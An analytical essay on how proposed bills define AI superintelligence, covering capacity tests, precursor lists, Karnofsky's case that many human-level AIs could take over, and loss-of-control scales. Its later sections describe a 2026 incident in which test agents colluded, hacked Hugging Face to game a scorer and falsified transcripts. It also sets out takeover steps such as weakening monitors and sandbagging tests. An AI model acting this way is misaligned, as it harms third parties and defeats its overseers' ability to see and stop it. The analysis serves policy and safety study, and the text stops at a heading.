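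Writers on AI risk divide the argument in different ways. The paper that Cappelen and his co-authors were defending has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise covers the attempt, its success and the deaths in a single claim. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used a longer argument in 2022, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lays out premise by premise. Its premises include that some capable systems develop goals their makers did not intend, that they seek power to achieve those goals, that humanity permanently loses power, and that this loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument ends there, and since people can live through an existential catastrophe, using it to argue for extinction requires a further premise that everyone dies.

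A long chain makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it can also make disaster look less likely than it is, because the product covers only one route. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an analyst can leave out the other branches only by assuming that their probability is zero. The complete formula is

P(extinction | capacity) = the product above + P(extinction without a successful takeover | capacity).

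Several quite different things belong in the added term:

- A takeover attempt could fail and still kill everyone, for instance by setting off a nuclear and biological war that nobody wins.
- People could hand over decisions little by little, without any system trying to seize power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes such accumulative risks from decisive ones, in which a single overwhelming event does the damage.
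- Weaker AI could kill everyone by one of the routes outside the definition, even in a world that also contains a capable system.
- A capable system could make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of something else.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues for taking side effects seriously. It concerns "prepotent" AI, which would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could not stop. This concept is an earlier relative of the capacity definition, and it already assumes that resistance fails. Extinction still doesn't follow without another premise, which *ARCHES* calls the Human Fragility Argument. People need a narrow range of temperatures, a particular mix of gases in the air, food, clean water and so on, so most states the Earth could be in would kill us. If somebody deploys prepotent AI without any effort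 to make it safe, it will probably bring about one of those states.

The premise about the Earth is hard to dispute. The conclusion is less secure, because the number of possible states is weak evidence of which one a particular machine would produce. Builders reliably produce houses, even though most possible arrangements of bricks are not houses. The argument also applies only where developers make no effort at safety, and they make at least some. But it shows that a system could kill everyone without trying to take power from us, a possibility the three-step formula leaves out.

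### One word with two meanings

The bill invites another mistake, this time about what companies are building. It uses the name "superintelligence" both for systems that pass the performance test and for systems that pass the capacity test. Someone could therefore argue as follows:

1. AI companies are building superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence can disempower humanity.
3. Therefore, AI companies are building something that can disempower humanity.

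Each premise is easy to defend by itself, but the conclusion follows only if "superintelligence" means the same thing in both. In *Reflections*, a blog post from January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim at superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". The first premise is probably true if the word means a system that exceeds people at most mental tasks, and the second is true by definition if it means a system with the capacity to disempower humanity. Philosophers call switching between two meanings like this equivocation.

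We can repair the argument by using one meaning of "superintelligence" throughout, but then one of the premises becomes harder to defend. If the word means high performance, the second premise becomes an empirical claim, and the AI office worker is an apparent counterexample. If it means the capacity to disempower humanity, the first premise asserts that companies are building machines with that capacity, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Both repairs need the additional premise that the high-performing systems companies are building, in the numbers that will be run, will be able to disempower humanity.

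Carlsmith's argument narrows this gap by defining "advanced capability" as outperforming people at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion. A system far better than the best humans at all of these could much more plausibly take power than one slightly better at bookkeeping and contract law. But the claim that it could take power still needs an argument, because power also depends on money, weapons and allies.

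The missing premise is easy to overlook in ordinary speech. In an interview carried by Fortune, Sanders asked whether we really want a superintelligence that "when it becomes smarter than human beings could act independently of human control". He may be right that an AI smarter than humans could act outside their control, but he gives no reason for this in that sentence. Acting outside human control also falls short of disempowering humanity. The Morris worm, which a graduate student released on the early internet in 1988, spread well beyond his control and disabled thousands of computers, but it put no government in danger.

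Philosophers have had a similar dispute about the word "intelligence". In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examined a standard argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They thought the first premise was about general intelligence, which includes the ability to reason about ethics and reflect on one's own goals, while the second was about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. On that reading, the argument is invalid because its premises use "intelligence" in different senses.

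Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine whose only goal is to win at Go could understand the thought that killing everyone is bad, but would judge it false by its own standard if the killings made no difference to how many games it won. He admitted that some of this depends on the unsettled question of whether there are objective moral truths. Whether or not he is right about Go machines, he answered the charge of equivocation in the right way, by picking one meaning and defending every premise under it. A supporter of the bill who argues from the capacity test has to do the same, with evidence that particular systems have, or will have, the capacity.

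### Whether the wording assumes the conclusion

A critic might go further and say that the sponsors have tried to win the argument by definition. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described how this can work in "Persuasive Definitions" (*Mind*, 1938), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. Stevenson thought that many words have both a descriptive meaning and an emotive one, the feelings they express or arouse. A persuasive definition changes what a word describes but keeps its emotive meaning, so that people come to feel the same way about something new.

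CNRS's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* recounts Stevenson's example of two people discussing a mutual friend. One says the friend lacks culture because he has little education and makes obvious literary references. The other replies that culture in the "true" sense is imaginative sensitivity and originality, which the friend has. Neither has learned anything new about him, but the second speaker has applied the praise in the word "culture" to different qualities. Stevenson noted that "true" and "real" often signal this move, and Altman used one of them.

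Whether "superintelligence" carries a fixed feeling that a definition could move depends on the audience. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* describes it as a nebulous word for either humanity's greatest technical achievement or its downfall. Meta evidently expected people to like the word when it named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. For readers of Bostrom, though, it suggests a machine that could end humanity.

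For that second audience, the complaint has some merit against the performance test, especially in the September 3 summary, which requires a system only to match people, though the dread is unchanged. Someone who supports a ban because they fear the machine Bostrom describes may not notice that the ban also covers a very good AI office assistant.

The capacity test is harder to attack this way, because it makes the danger explicit. Leslie Allan describes persuasive definitions, in Stevenson's sense, as attempts to make the speaker's moral convictions "true by definition". The capacity test makes it true by definition that superintelligence could disempower humanity. But we can't infer anything about an actual machine from this, or settle whether to ban such machines. That depends on what else they could do and how likely they are to use their power. Stevenson also did not condemn all persuasive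 definitions. He wrote in *Ethics and Language* (1944) that when a word is strongly emotive, "to choose a definition is to plead a cause", and pleading a cause is a large part of a legislator's job.

Laws also often define things by the danger they pose. The federal law against bringing dangerous weapons into government buildings covers anything "readily capable of causing death or serious bodily injury", apart from pocket knives with blades shorter than two and a half inches. A kitchen knife can meet that definition even if it never kills anyone. The law defines a class by what its members could do, and Congress decides separately what to forbid. This is a good answer to Reason's complaint that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Waiting for the harm would also make little sense if the harm were the end of human self-government.

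The comparison with knives is less useful as a guide to evidence. Courts know what a knife can do from thousands of years of stabbings, but nobody has ever seen a machine disempower humanity. The bill also bans systems with precursors to superintelligence. It defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. A knife could kill someone directly, whereas a system with this trait could lead to another system, which could disempower humanity if it tried, and might or might not kill anyone if it succeeded.

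## What it takes to have the capacity, and how anyone could tell

A ban on building superintelligence has to apply before the machine harms anyone, so whoever enforces the capacity test must judge what a system could do if it tried, even though it has never tried. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what makes such claims true. Most of them were interested in free will, but several of their examples fit the phrase "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute" well.

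### What "could" means

In *Ethics* (1912), the philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that when we say we could have done something, we often mean that we would have done it if we had chosen to. Philosophers call this the conditional analysis of ability. It leads to the strict reading of "sufficient capabilities", under which one failed attempt shows that a system lacked the capacity at the time.

J. L. Austin objected in a 1956 lecture, "Ifs and Cans", with the case of a golfer who misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. The golfer has the ability even though he failed. Anthony Kenny described the opposite case in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), where a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in his life without having the ability to do so. An ability therefore requires some reliability, though not certainty, and the word "sufficient" doesn't specify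 how much. A low success rate might be enough to worry a legislator, especially if the system could try more than once, although a failed takeover would probably put every government on guard.

Moore's analysis also seems to give the wrong answer for people who can't bring themselves to try. In "Cans Without Ifs" (1968), Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets. If he chose to take one he would succeed, since he only has to move his hand, yet it seems wrong to say that he can. Similarly, an AI model might have every skill a takeover requires, but its training might prevent it from ever starting one. A legislator has good reason to say that this model has the capacity, since it would still have the skills if somebody trained the aversion away.

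C. B. Martin's "Dispositions and Conditionals" (1994) describes a device that senses when something is about to touch an electrical wire and switches the current. If the device cuts the current at that instant, the wire is live whenever nobody is touching it but never shocks anyone. A company could guard a powerful system in the same way, with a monitor that cuts the power as soon as an attack begins. If the monitor always worked, every attack would fail, so on Moore's analysis the system would lack the capacity. The company could then argue that its precautions make the system legal.

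A regulator would do better to count the defenses that would exist whatever the developer did, such as armies and other companies' security, and to ignore those that the developer could switch off. Ignoring all defenses and looking only at the system's skills would be a poor test, because almost anything could conquer a world with no defenses. Neither the September 3 summary nor the press accounts of the bill mention a rule about which defenses to count.

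Philosophers also distinguish general ability from specific ability. A pilot at home in bed has the general ability to fly a plane but not the specific ability to fly one right now. In "The Paradoxes of Time Travel" (1976), David Lewis wrote that he could speak Finnish, unlike an ape, because his larynx and nervous system allowed it. He also wrote that he couldn't speak Finnish, since he had never learned it. Both claims are true because they are relative to different facts about him.

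The claim that a system "could disempower humanity" is also incomplete until somebody states how much money and computing power the system has, what it can access, how good the world's defenses are, what rival AI systems would do, and how many copies of it are running.

### Hard cases

A system with all the necessary skills, running on a computer in a sealed room with no network connection, has the general ability to disempower humanity but not the specific ability, because it can't act from there. That isolation could fail. Somebody has to read the system's output for it to be of any use, and the system might persuade or fool that person. Anyone who copied the model onto an ordinary server would also end the isolation at once. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face. A law against building superintelligence therefore has good reason to cover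 the system in the sealed room, while a law that only restricts deployment could leave it out.

A model might write superb strategies but lose track of what it has already done when a job takes weeks. A network connection wouldn't fix that, and the words "plan and execute" exclude such a model unless people or other machines carry out its plans. A model that lacks only tools is close to qualifying, because developers routinely turn models that answer questions into agents by adding software that passes their answers to other programs as commands and feeds back the results. A regulator who tested such a model without that software would underestimate what it could do.

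A swarm may have the capacity even if no single member does, as with the ten million AI office workers. How much numbers help depends on the work. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, played a game against more than 50,000 people who voted online on each move. The crowd lost, though it played far better than most of its members could have, partly because a few strong young players advised it. Numbers help more with work that people can divide, such as searching millions of lines of software for flaws. Swarms also create a legal problem, because a regulator who examined the agents one at a time would find nothing to ban.

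A system that needs human helpers can still have the capacity to disempower humanity. Getting other people to act is an ability, and most political power depends on it. Nobody says Napoleon was unable to defeat Prussia because he needed an army. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the text behind Alex Sobel's bill in the British Parliament, counts an AI system as acting independently even if people supply the resources or access, or carry out tasks at the system's direction. If a person meaningfully directs the important steps, the system isn't independent. This is a sensible place to draw the line, although the helpers still affect whether the system would succeed, because they might refuse once they understood what they were helping to do.

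Nuclear-armed states show the difference between destruction and disempowerment, although the American bill doesn't apply to them because they aren't AI systems. Russia could kill hundreds of millions of people, but it couldn't make the survivors in Brazil and Indonesia obey it. If a government gave a simple program control of its missiles, with instructions to launch them all when a sensor detected an explosion, the program would be extremely dangerous, perhaps more so than many of the systems the bill bans. But it would fail the capacity test because it couldn't plan anything. Nearly all the danger would come from the missiles, since the same program would threaten nobody if it ran in a bank.

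### Whether human-level AI would be enough

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems about as capable as people could defeat humanity if there were a lot of them and they worked together. Many people assume that only a machine far cleverer than any human could do so. By defeat he meant that the systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumed for the sake of argument that they would want to.

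The numbers come from the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. If training takes T operations and one copy needs r operations per second, the same computers could afterward run

copies for one year = T / (r × 3.2 × 10⁷),

because a year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that T is 10³⁰ and r is 10¹⁴. The answer is about 300 million copies. Karnofsky's own estimate, which he based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, was several hundred million. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and do research that let more copies run on each one.

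This estimate may be too high for the AI that companies now build. Since 2022, developers have found that models solve harder problems if they do more computation on each one. Running a copy at its best may therefore cost much more than the training cost suggests, in which case the company could run fewer copies. But the argument can still hold even if the estimate is much too high, because thirty million tireless, coordinated experts would be a formidable opponent.

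Karnofsky expected people to give AI most of its power because doing so would be profitable. In his scenario, the systems mostly behave well while companies and governments give them a growing role in the economy, and perhaps control of robots and weapons. The systems act together only when they have a good chance of winning. He compared this to a revolution, in which rebels mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks. He expected some warning signs but doubted they would be enough, because people can go from peace to revolt quickly once they see an opportunity. The hardest part for the AI would be securing computers that people couldn't switch off. He thought a large population of systems could probably do this with help from human allies or by hiding its activity.

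Several objections concern physical limits on speed. Copying a scientist a million times doesn't make cells divide faster or concrete set sooner. If a project is 80% thinking and 20% waiting for physical processes, even infinitely fast thinking makes it only five times faster, because the waiting remains. Robots, factories and weapons also take time to build, so a takeover that had to be finished in a week would run into these limits. Karnofsky's slower version largely avoids them, because people would build the machines over years for their own reasons.

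AI also depends on human industry. Data centers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips. If the people who do this work stopped, the machines would eventually stop too. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI could soon do without us, but a weaker objection to the idea that it could disempower us. Rulers have always depended on the people who grow their food, and most of them kept power anyway. Still, dependence gives workers some leverage. An AI that needed engineers in Taiwan and truck drivers in Texas would have to deceive, pay or threaten them to keep them working until it could replace them.

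Another objection is that people won't give AI enough access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would continue to spread slowly into tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* answers with an incident from July 2025, when the social network X released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". The company took Grok down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions after it returned. The incident shows that a company can put an untested system in front of millions of people, any of whom might become a human helper for an AI that needs one because it has no body. It doesn't show that generals will be as careless with missiles.

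The most serious objection is that the defenders would have AI too. If ten companies and five governments have systems of similar strength, one hostile system would face the others as well as the human population. A world takeover also reverses some of the advantage that cybersecurity experts often attribute to attackers, who need to find only one hole while defenders have to close them all. An attacker that seizes one country's computers still has to deal with every other country that could strike back or cut off its electricity.

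Karnofsky replies that a balance of power helps only if the AI systems are on different sides. If they share goals that differ from ours, and cooperate, he thinks the relevant comparison is between AI and humanity. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the systems would cooperate with each other, not how capable any one of them is. Copies of one model might cooperate easily, but systems trained by rival companies for different purposes might have no more reason to trust each other than to trust us. They might also betray a conspiracy if their developers rewarded them for it.

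A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that it isn't enough for the first very capable system to be safe. Every later system must also be safe, or the existing ones must be able to stop it. Whether they could depends partly on whether attack is easier than defense, and partly on timing. A hostile system with a six-month lead over every rival may succeed where an identical one would fail if released after the rivals had caught up.

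Karnofsky makes a good case that huge numbers of human-level AI systems could disempower us if they cooperated and people had already given them a large role in the economy. He doesn't show that a newly trained human-level model already has that capacity. The capacity he describes belongs to a population of machines in a particular kind of economy, which makes it much harder to measure than a property of a single model.

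### Why nobody can test for it directly

Nobody can test this capacity directly, because a system that passed would have disempowered humanity. Testers could build a simulated world and let the system try to take it over, but they would first need to know how governments, armies, eight billion people and other AI systems would respond. War games have the same difficulty on a smaller scale, and the umpires' judgment decides much of the result. An umpire who is worse at planning than the player may not be able to tell whether a plan is brilliant or foolish.

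Another approach is to test the parts, as the United States does with its nuclear weapons. It has not exploded one since 1992, and its laboratories check the arsenal with computer simulations and experiments on components. This works because physicists can compare their calculations with data from more than a thousand earlier explosions. No AI has ever taken over, so researchers who test an AI's separate abilities have no such data to compare their results with.

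Without such data, small errors in estimating the success rate at each stage become large errors in estimating the chance of a successful takeover. Suppose a takeover has 20 independent stages and fails if any stage fails. A system that succeeds at each stage 95% of the time completes all 20 about 36% of the time. At 99% per stage, the figure is 82%. Testers might struggle to tell those two systems apart. In a real attempt, a capable system could recover from some mistakes and defenders would learn from others, so even perfect measurements of each stage wouldn't establish whether the system could take over.

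Success on a test is also stronger evidence of ability than failure is of inability. A model that breaks into a practice network can break into similar networks, but one that fails may have had poor tools or too little time, or may have recognized the test and held back. Tests therefore tend to show the least that a system can do. Most tests also examine only one model or a small team of agents, so they reveal little about what ten million copies could do together.

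Lawmakers have nevertheless begun to write bills that depend on such judgments. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that followed the Hugging Face hack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI that it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". This is also a definition by capacity, though its threshold is presumably much lower than the disempowerment of humanity. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more bills, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up tests for advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. A model could be blocked for any danger serious enough to justify keeping it off the market, without proof that it could overthrow humanity.

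### What the precursors indicate

The superintelligence bills deal with the problem by listing precursors, which are easier to observe. Together, Reason and Roll Call name five of the six precursors in the American bill: automating or greatly accelerating AI research, hacking into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions. The September 3 summary from Sanders and Casar also describes subverting shutdown commands as a dangerous capability, which the new department would have developers remove.

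The British bill lists four precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. It treats automated AI research separately, as an "accelerant", and computing power as a resource for the government to monitor.

| Ability | Which bill | What it indicates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Both | Much more capable systems may arrive soon, leaving less time to prepare | Whether those systems will have access to anything, or get past anyone's defenses |
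| Hacking | Both | Possible control over computers that banks, armies and governments rely on | Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws |
| Developing weapons | Both; the British list also includes drones and robots | The means to kill or threaten large numbers of people | A design isn't a working weapon, and killing people isn't the same as ruling the survivors |
| Deceiving or manipulating people | Both; the British bill requires that it lead people to do serious harm | The means to recruit helpers and to hide a plan | A poker program that bluffs also deceives people |
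| Modifying its own functions | American | Earlier tests and limits may no longer apply | A spam filter that learns from new messages arguably does this too |
| Acquiring money | British | The means to rent computers and hire people | Banks and governments can freeze accounts |

The two bills connect precursors to superintelligence in different ways. The American bill's phrase "could lead to" suggests that a precursor helps to cause superintelligence. That fits automated research, since a system that does research can help to build a better system. It fits deception badly, because lying to people would be useful in a takeover but doesn't make a machine more intelligent. In the British bill, a precursor skill is one in which improvement is a reasonable sign that superintelligence is near. This makes the British list easier to defend, because a skill can be a sign of superintelligence without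 helping to cause it or being useful in a takeover.

The signs also fit what they are meant to indicate quite well, because hacking, manipulation, money and weapons would all plausibly help a system defeat the British state's institutions. ControlAI's text also requires the system to be able to cause serious damage to national security by doing so, which excludes a program that merely helps smugglers avoid the police.

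The American bill bans any system with a precursor outright, while the British bill mainly restricts improving the four skills. It requires developers to take precautions, such as filtering training data, against making models materially better at these skills, and makes it a crime to set out to improve them as a step toward superintelligence. Existing abilities would largely stay legal. Automated AI research is treated more harshly, with a maximum sentence of life in prison, the same as for building superintelligence.

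Both lists leave out some of what would matter most in a takeover. The table omits skill at carrying out a long plan while opponents try to stop it, although "plan and execute" refers to that skill. Neither list measures how well millions of copies work together. Because the lists cover only what systems can do, they also miss most of the conditions that turn a general ability into a specific one. A system with all the listed abilities might still fail against well-prepared defenders with their own AI, and a system with only moderate skills might succeed if a government had put it in charge of the army.

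Developers could also design around a list. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons covered certain models by name and others by features such as bayonet mounts, and manufacturers soon sold similar rifles without the features. A company can't remove a model's skill at deception as easily as a bayonet mount, because the same understanding of people makes the model a good teacher or negotiator. But it could train the model to do badly on the regulator's tests. The British bill partly addresses this by letting the government set test thresholds that count as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of a material improvement.

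The American list also covers too much. Reason bases its complaint about existing AI on the sponsors' own press release, which describes current models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". A supporter could reply that a warning sign is useful only if it appears before the thing it warns of. That is true, and a warning sign can be worth having even if it sometimes gives false alarms. But false alarms matter more under the American bill, because some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. It would be reasonable to do further tests on a system with one precursor, but the case for banning it outright depends on how quickly that precursor could lead to superintelligence.

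### Where AI systems stood in late 2026

AI agents became much better at working alone in 2026. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at its introduction scored 2.5%. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. This is strong evidence that agents can now complete many kinds of professional work, and the speed of the change matters as much as the score. But the index doesn't test agents against opposition. An agent attempting a takeover would face people working hard to defeat it, probably for much longer than a typical freelance job lasts.

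In cybersecurity, the Hugging Face incident showed that models could break into another company's systems without anyone telling them to. Law360 describes the hack as inadvertent and autonomous. OpenAI and Anthropic later found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. In response, the National Security Agency called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards, Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

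Both cases are evidence of the hacking ability that the bills list, but they also show how much depends on who finds a flaw first. The companies told the government about the cryptographic weaknesses, which gave defenders time to act. If a hostile system had found the same weaknesses and kept them secret, it would have had an advantage that no test of its skills alone could reveal. Even then, breaking codes would be only one part of a takeover, and governments can fall back on couriers, paper and soldiers who know each other by sight.

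The evidence on AI research is more mixed. On November 5, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, Reason reported. METR had access to internal data, which makes its estimate more credible than a company's own claim. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

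Google DeepMind had reached a different conclusion about its own work in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet the company found no significant acceleration in its progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One would expect this if writing code was no longer the slowest part of the work, since researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

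The two findings can both be true. They concern different companies and different measures, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where success is easy to score and a model can practice. Google's position also became less clear a month later. In an interview published on November 29, its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

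Casar responded to the trend by proposing a narrower law. The day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and he later told a podcast that a "skinny bill" might win some Republican support. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it, so a narrower bill would need a definition that separates a model that helps an engineer fix a program from one that runs a research project by itself. The British bill tries to draw this line based on whether the AI shapes the goals or methods of the research without a person approving them before each important stage. Under that test, a company could use AI heavily and stay within the law if its researchers made those decisions themselves, but also if they just signed off on whatever the AI proposed.

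None of this shows that any existing system can disempower humanity. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report is evidence against it, since METR attributed the low risk from the company's models mainly to their limited capabilities. That protection weakens as models improve, and if AI is speeding up AI research, regulators will have less time between the first convincing precursor and a system that meets the capacity test.

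## Loss of control, disempowerment and extinction told apart

Warnings about AI often conflate four conditions: an AI system acts autonomously, acts outside human control, disempowers humanity, or causes human extinction. Each is more serious than the one before, and none implies the next.

An agent that fixes software bugs overnight acts autonomously because nobody approves each step, but it is still under control because its owner can read the log in the morning and switch it off. A system is outside human control when nobody can direct or stop it. The Morris worm came close to this in 1988, but humanity kept as much say over its own future as before. Humanity is disempowered if it loses that say, even if people survive, and extinct if nobody survives.

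Extinction can also happen without loss of control, as it would if a government built a machine to kill everyone and the machine worked as designed.

### How bad a loss of control has to be

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control narrowly, as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". For this to happen, the systems would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the access and opportunity. The American bill's capacity test includes only the first condition. Some experts think the result could be as severe as human extinction, while others find such outcomes implausible.

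The previous edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organization Apollo Research, pointed out that this left it unclear whether a loss that people could reverse at enormous cost would count. The new wording includes such losses.

Other official definitions are much broader. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing. That is a loss of control under the bill, and under a literal reading of the European code, even though the company easily stopped the agent.

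To separate such mishaps from catastrophes, Stix and colleagues proposed a scale with three degrees:

- deviation, which causes some harm but is easy to contain;
- bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain;
- strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

They arrived at these by reading 130 works on AI risk, in which they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They converted each estimate to a score out of 100:

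score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

The top of the scale is therefore $550 trillion, and every tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points. Deviation ends at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. The dollar figure is the US government's 2011 threshold for calling a cyberattack on data a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, and the other four ended in extinction.

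The scale is useful for comparing power cuts, pandemics and wars, but it can't measure disempowerment. Stix and colleagues gave severity and persistence separate axes but used the same dollar figure for both, so every scenario gets the same score twice. That is reasonable for a power cut, which costs more the longer it lasts, but not for a world in which machines rule permanently and the economy booms, because the disempowerment would be total and the economic damage might be zero. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of the study because it was too uncertain for their method.

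Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classifies losses of control mainly by whether people can regain control. He notes that an irreversible loss could leave people permanently marginalized rather than extinct. He adds that better preparation can make an otherwise irreversible loss reversible. For example, people may be able to recover from such an attack if staff can physically cut power to data centers and energy plants in a way that software cannot override. Whether a loss is permanent therefore depends on the world's defenses as well as on the AI. Recovery could still be terrible, because the most drastic measures he describes include shutting down electricity grids.

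### What happened in July 2026

The hack of Hugging Face shows how much the choice of definition matters. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to be isolated from one another, and some were mistakenly given impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

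They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

The two accounts differ slightly on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI emphasizes that they were looking for solutions to cheat with, whereas METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Neither was necessary, because the agents had already found a way to work out the answers, and the scorer would have accepted those answers. METR's counts are approximate because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes, to read the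 transcripts.

The agents acted autonomously. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organization's systems from start to finish on their own.

It is harder to say whether the agents were outside human control. The main message board began on July 8, and OpenAI's security alert came on July 19. One of its teams had noticed similar activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know what it meant. For those eleven days nobody was directing the agents, but OpenAI could have stopped them at any time if it had understood what they were doing. Once it did, it began shutting down the tests and later locked away the main model's weights. Hugging Face had by then contained the intrusion itself.

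This was a loss of control under a literal reading of the European code, since OpenAI had failed to direct its models reliably. It was not one under the international report's narrower definition, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" about the possibility of such incidents, which fits the narrower definition, but the company also has an obvious interest in describing it mildly.

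The narrower definition has a weakness: people who could regain control but don't know they need to are in control only in a rather theoretical sense. If a system hides well enough, they may not try until regaining control has become very difficult. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, where an agent had disguised what it was doing. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but a human investigator would read the same records.

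The incident was a deviation on the scale from Stix and colleagues. Forlini (2026) reported in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that the incident was costing OpenAI millions of dollars. If the total were $5 million, the score would be 45, and the damage would have to be 280 times greater to reach the next category. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold, which could cost far more, but the company chose to delay it as a precaution.

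The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, uses a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the July hack at Level 2, along with incidents involving Anthropic's models. In IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Level 2 covers isolated or sporadic incidents outside the laboratory. The falsified transcripts, which METR reported almost three weeks after IST's assessment, look like evidence of strategic concealment, which is part of Level 4. But Level 4 incidents are also widespread, so Level 2 or 3 still seems about right. Even Level 5, where corrective measures fail and large-scale harm occurs, doesn't require humanity to lose power.

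The July incident was nowhere near disempowerment. The agents briefly controlled some computers belonging to a few technology companies, and no government lost any authority. Still, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was alarmed by how far the agents had gone. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was measuring progress in how many agents cooperated, how ambitious they were and how much they deceived, not estimating the probability of a takeover.

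According to Cotra, agents would still have to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. The company would also have to hand over more and more of its work to them, and governments and armies would have to come to depend on the result. She thought agents would probably be capable of the first stage within six months. The halfway mark may be a fair description on her measure, but the agents had barely begun to gain actual power over people.

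### What it means to lose power

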